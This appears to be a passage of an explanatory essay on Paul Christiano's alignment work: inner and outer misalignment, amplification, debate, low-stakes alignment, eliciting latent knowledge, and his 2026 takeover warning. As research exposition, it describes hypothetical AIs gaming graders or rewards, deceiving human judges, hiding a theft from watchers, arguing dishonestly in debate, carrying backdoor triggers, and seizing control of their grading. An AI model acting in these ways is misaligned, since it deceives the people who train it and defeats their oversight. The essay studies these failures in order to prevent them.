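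*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* (Leong, 2024) describes a harder case. Developers reward an AI for correct answers and penalise it for wrong ones, and the AI kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, so the failure looks like outer misalignment. But rewarding correct answers also seems right for a system that answers questions, which makes the failure look inner. Under Ngo's first definition it is clearly outer, because the AI scores well by kidnapping people. Someone who disagrees thinks the objective for a narrow job need not cover everything else the system might do.

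Shah argued in January 2023 that people are often confused when they sort failures into outer and inner. One reason is that an objective may not have a definite score for situations outside training, particularly when the scores come from human judges. Suppose a deployed model deceives people in a way that no judge encountered. If the deception would have fooled the judges too, they would have rewarded it, so the failure looks outer. But no judge did reward it, so the model must have extended what it learned from good feedback, which makes the failure look inner. Asking whether the feedback people actually gave was bad is more useful, because developers can check and correct that feedback.

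Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) goes further, objecting to a plan with three steps: write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and make the AI care about nothing else. Turner thinks that writing an objective safe enough for a clever system to pursue directly is harder than the whole alignment problem. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because an objective is meant to shape the model and can do that without stating what the model should want. For example, a parent may praise a child for returning a lost purse. A child who ended up wanting only praise would have learned the wrong lesson. The parent succeeds if the child comes to care about the owner, even though by the plan's standards outer alignment has failed, because praise is a poor measure of honesty, and inner alignment has failed,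 because the child cares about something other than praise.

This is a strong argument against treating the two halves as separate jobs that each need a complete solution, but a weaker one against using them to describe what went wrong. An objective that regularly rewards lying will still tend to make a model less honest, and it helps to have a name for that mistake. A reply to Leong's post makes a similar distinction between naming a danger and planning a solution. AI control methods, for example, limit the damage a misaligned model can do without making it aligned, so they address the danger of inner misalignment without achieving inner alignment. Christiano later came to prefer a division based on how much harm a single mistake could do.

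### Training results from 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of training older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, though giving advice is a different task from the one tested. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act also helped, as did training on stories of AIs behaving well.

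The poor result of direct training can be classed as a failure of either inner or outer alignment. If the objective was good conduct in general, the failure was one of inner alignment, because the examples were correct but the model learned something narrower from them, as it did in the maze. If the objective was good conduct in cases like the test, the model learned exactly that, and the failure was one of outer alignment, because the developers had chosen too narrow an objective. The classification depends on whether the training examples count as part of the objective, and researchers use the terms both ways. Either way, the developers need different examples.

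The division gives a reason to distrust a high score on a test that resembles the training, but it doesn't explain why practice in advising others would work better than practice on the test itself. Turner's view comes closer to explaining this, because the advice training did not directly score the conduct the developers cared about, yet still seems to have shaped it. But that explanation comes after the fact, and Anthropic could not have used Turner's view to choose which of many indirect lessons to try.

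Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the feedback was sound, this is a failure of inner alignment in Christiano's sense. It is less like the failure that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, in which a model consistently pursues a goal of its own. Once developers know that a maze-solving model heads for red things, they can predict what it will do in the next maze. A model whose good character depends on the context may have no such goal to find, so developers would have to check its behaviour in each kind of situation.

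## Learning from a teacher, going beyond one, and Christiano's own priorities

Developers who want better training examples need a teacher who can tell good behaviour from bad. In Christiano's scheme, the teacher may be a person, a group or another AI. The lowest division of his tree depends on how much the teacher understands. He considered learning from a teacher to be roughly the easy part of outer alignment, and going beyond any teacher to be the hard part.

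### Imitation, feedback and inferred preferences

Suppose a housing association wants a model to answer tenants' letters as well as its best clerk does. With imitation, developers train the model on the clerk's past replies until it writes what the clerk would have written. With feedback, the model drafts replies, the clerk says which are better, and training makes replies like those more likely. With preference inference, the model infers from the clerk's past replies what the clerk is trying to achieve, perhaps quick repairs without promises the association can't keep, and then looks for replies that achieve it.

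Imitation reproduces the clerk's bad habits along with the good ones, and it usually takes more of the clerk's time than the other methods. Feedback rewards whatever the clerk approves of. Unless the clerk checks, a reply saying a plumber is on the way will score well even if nobody has called one. Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually that the clerk acts close to optimally. If the clerk writes worse replies on Fridays because of tiredness, the model may infer that people who write on Fridays matter less to the clerk.

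Christiano helped develop the feedback method. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which was better, which took about 900 answers. Nobody had to perform a backflip or define one mathematically, so feedback can already teach a system to do things its teacher can't, provided the teacher can recognise them.

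### Beyond what the teacher understands

In 2018 Christiano gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse such proposals, they give up many things AI could do for them, and less careful rivals won't give those things up.

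One way out is to train the model on cases the teacher understands and hope that it extrapolates to the rest, but machine-learning systems have often extrapolated poorly. Researchers study the problem by having a weak model teach a strong one. In a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, GPT-4 learned language tasks from the answers, including the mistakes, of a model about as able as GPT-2. With a method that encouraged it to favour its own answers over the teacher's, GPT-4 performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher but well below its own ability. It gained much less at predicting which replies people prefer, the task closest to training on human feedback. Anthropic describes a more recent study that uses the same setup to represent people overseeing models that write more code than anyone can read. The comparison with human oversight is imperfect because researchers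 in these experiments know the right answers and can see where the strong model has gone wrong.

Another option is to infer what the teacher values from what the teacher does, but the same behaviour can reflect either an aim or a mistake. A chess player who loses a queen may have blundered while trying to win, or may have been trying to lose. To pursue the player's goal better than the player does, a system has to make assumptions about which moves were blunders, and a wrong assumption could do as much damage as a wrong objective.

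Christiano told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, that he used to believe alignment required an AI to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By then he thought it was enough for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences, including their wish to stay informed and in control, because they could then correct its course later. An AI can respect that wish without knowing what an ideal society looks like.

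The remaining option is to build a better teacher, which makes imitation and feedback usable again. Most of Christiano's own work went into amplification, one way of building such a teacher.

### Amplification

Suppose the housing association asks whether a 400-page lease lets a landlord raise the rent next year. The clerk has an hour and a model that can reliably read only 20 pages at a time.

1. The clerk divides the lease into 20 parts, gives each part to a copy of the model, and asks which clauses concern rent.
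2. The copies find clause 31, which allows an increase every April, and clause 88, which forbids any increase in the first five years. The clerk asks another copy when the lease began. It began three years ago.
3. The clerk puts these answers together and concludes that the landlord can't raise the rent next year.
4. Developers train a new model to give that answer directly from the whole lease, along with thousands of other answers reached in the same way. Christiano calls this step distillation.
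5. The clerk starts again with copies of the new model. Twenty of them can read 8,000 pages, so the clerk can now ask which of 20 landlords are about to raise their rents.

In each round the teacher is the clerk plus the copies, and together they should give better answers than the single model that learns from them. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way. A slow search through possible moves found better moves than its neural network chose alone, and training on the search results improved the network's choices. But the rules of Go determine who wins, whereas amplification has no such outside check on its answers.

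*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on five algorithmic problems, including finding the shortest path through a network. A short program, rather than a person, split the problems into parts. The models learned to solve them with at most a modest slowdown compared with models trained on the correct answers. But the researchers had chosen problems they knew how to split, whereas the method assumes that people can split almost any important question into parts that someone can answer without seeing the whole.

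*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which Christiano co-wrote, was a harder test of that assumption. A version of GPT-3 summarised sections of a book, then summarised the summaries. People who had read the books gave 5 per cent of the model's summaries six out of seven, about the average for a summary written by a person, and 15 per cent of them five. A likely difficulty is that a detail in chapter two may matter only because of something in the last chapter, which the copy of the model summarising chapter two hasn't seen.

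Small errors also add up. If each copy reads its part of the lease correctly 99 per cent of the time, all 20 will be right 82 per cent of the time. If each part depends on 20 smaller ones, the chance that all 400 answers are right is under 2 per cent. Asking three copies every question and taking the majority answer raises that to about 89 per cent, but only if their mistakes are independent, and a sentence that confuses one copy will probably confuse all three. Christiano proposed showing each copy as little text as possible, since short, simple inputs should rarely cause such confusion, but this makes the chapter-two problem worse.

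Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that if no single copy is very clever, a very clever whole must get its cleverness from the way the copies work together. But if working together can produce abilities that no copy has, it might also produce aims that no copy has. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano said that researchers at MIRI thought he had only moved the core difficulty elsewhere. He granted that something remained to be shown, but thought they hadn't established that there was a core difficulty. He compared the task to breeding a docile, friendly animal slightly cleverer than a human, which would then help breed the next one. This seemed feasible to him, but he suspected that MIRI's researchers expected the friendliness to break down gradually over many generations.

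*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the pessimists. It models a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next, and estimates the chain's success rate from games between language models. A gap of 400 Elo points in chess means the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the opponent gets. With that gap between the first overseer and the last AI, the best chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debating game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in three others. Larger gaps lowered the rates further. But in these games the overseer faces a model that is trying to beat it, whereas the hope behind amplification is that a model trained in small steps never becomes an opponent.

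### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides who has won. If one AI cites clause 31 of the lease and the other replies with clause 88, the clerk has to read two clauses instead of 400 pages. This works if judging an argument is easier than making one, and if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that debate and amplification ought to be very similar in theory, and that people at OpenAI who had started from either one were ending up with much the same experiments.

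However, a dishonest debater can give an argument with hundreds of steps, one of them false, and an honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the false step. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution, in which one AI splits its claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how probable each part is. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing effort as a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the verdict doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. This assumption may exclude the long, fragile arguments that a dishonest debater would choose. The proof also doesn't show whether people judge as well as the theory requires.

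### How Christiano arrived at amplification

On his slide, Christiano highlighted the boxes for the areas where he spent most of his time. In interviews from the summer of 2019, he explained his reasons for taking the route that led to amplification.

He told AI Impacts that if misalignment would reduce the value of the future by 10 per cent, thorough preparation might halve that loss, and one more researcher might contribute a thousandth of the improvement. That researcher would then save one part in 20,000 of the future's whole value, which he called a good deal. He said he had made the numbers up, and they depend heavily on how few people were working on the problem. Even so, they explain why he chose this branch. He also thought alignment was an unusually crisp problem.

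On the alignment tax, Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones at everything. He thought MIRI's researchers were more willing to settle for an AI that did one thing, such as copying a strawberry without damaging anything else. Settling for that makes sense for someone who thinks alignment is close to impossible and hopes a single safe system could be enough, but Christiano was less pessimistic.

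Christiano worked on learning algorithms because learning seemed likely to play a part in powerful AI, even if other techniques did too. He expected work on other algorithms, such as expert systems, to raise many of the same problems. He doubted that any final method would look much like amplification as he had written it down.

He set inner alignment aside with less argument, saying he hadn't thought about it that much. Adversarial training seemed to him close to working. But he recognised that an adversary may not find the signal that sets off the bad behaviour, a weakness the *Sleeper Agents* experiment later demonstrated. He hoped verification or better tools for inspecting models would make up for this.

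He also left out the question of whether an aligned AI would build aligned successors. MIRI's researchers tended to count this as part of the alignment problem. Christiano thought that AIs much smarter than today's researchers would be better placed to solve it, and that people had done enough if they left those AIs in about as good a position as their own.

These choices reflected Christiano's experience as a theorist, in which a cleanly stated algorithmic problem usually either turns out to be impossible or is solved after some years of work. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving alignment on paper before anyone needed the solution. He accepted that messier problems can take a lot of work, and alignment looks like one of them because its definition depends on the word "trying".

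### The move to theory and low-stakes alignment

In 2019 Christiano wanted more people for three kinds of work: theory, experiments on how well people can split questions and judge debates, and building the results into real models. OpenAI had just hired two people to expand the experiments. He later ran its language model alignment team, as Filan notes, and human feedback became a standard part of training chatbots. He left OpenAI in 2021. In *AMA*, a public question session that spring, he explained that he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work and had always expected to return to it. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where he would propose a training method, look for a plausible story in which it failed, and start again.

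When he wrote *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano was still looking for good objectives, but worried that "find a good objective" might be too vague to count as a problem. So he asked what would be left of alignment if no small group of decisions mattered much. In that case only the model's average behaviour over a long time would matter, and developers could keep collecting new examples and retraining. They would need a reliable way to judge the model's actions, but not a guarantee that it would never fail in a new situation. Preventing the rare decisions that do irreversible harm would be a separate problem.

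Suppose the housing association's model approves 1,000 repairs a week at about £100 each, and every Friday the staff check a sample and retrain the model. The model starts approving trivial jobs that tenants have marked "urgent", because in its training examples that word always went with a real emergency. By Friday it has wasted £5,000 on 50 of them.

In the 2019 tree, the staff would ask whether the objective was at fault. Outer alignment failed if they had rewarded the model for approving anything marked "urgent", while inner alignment failed if they had rewarded only sound decisions and the model picked up the wrong cue. In the 2021 division, the answer hardly matters, because the staff can spot and correct the bad approvals and the loss is small.

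Now suppose the model can also order demolitions, and a message marked "urgent" leads it to have a block of flats pulled down. The cause is the same as before, but retraining on Friday can't undo the demolition. The staff have to prevent even one such mistake, perhaps by requiring a person's signature.

The newer division is easier to apply, because people can estimate the damage from a mistake without settling what the objective was. Its weakness is that they may misjudge what a system can access. A model whose only job is to approve repairs is in a high-stakes position if it can find the password to the association's bank account. Low stakes also don't protect the association if its staff can't recognise a bad approval, because the losses will continue week after week.

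Christiano's next project dealt with that last difficulty. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know this, but the people watching the screen see nothing wrong and reward it. The three wanted a way to train the AI to report what it knows, even when no teacher could check the answer. Such a method would work even where amplification failed to make the teacher know as much as the model.

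### Government work and the 2026 warning

Christiano's work later spread to branches he had left to others. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he discussed responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. On the tree, such policies are a way of getting developers to pay the alignment tax. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security.

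He had also become more worried. In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Without a percentage for the later estimate, the size of the change is uncertain, but his 2023 takeover estimate had no such deadline.

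He said the cause was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. On his 2019 tree, this problem belongs under outer alignment, the branch where he had done most of his work. If a grader gives full marks to a program that only appears to work, the objective has rewarded the wrong thing. A model trained this way could even be inner aligned by Christiano's definition, if it pursued its score just as robustly in new situations, which might include a chance to take control of the grading.
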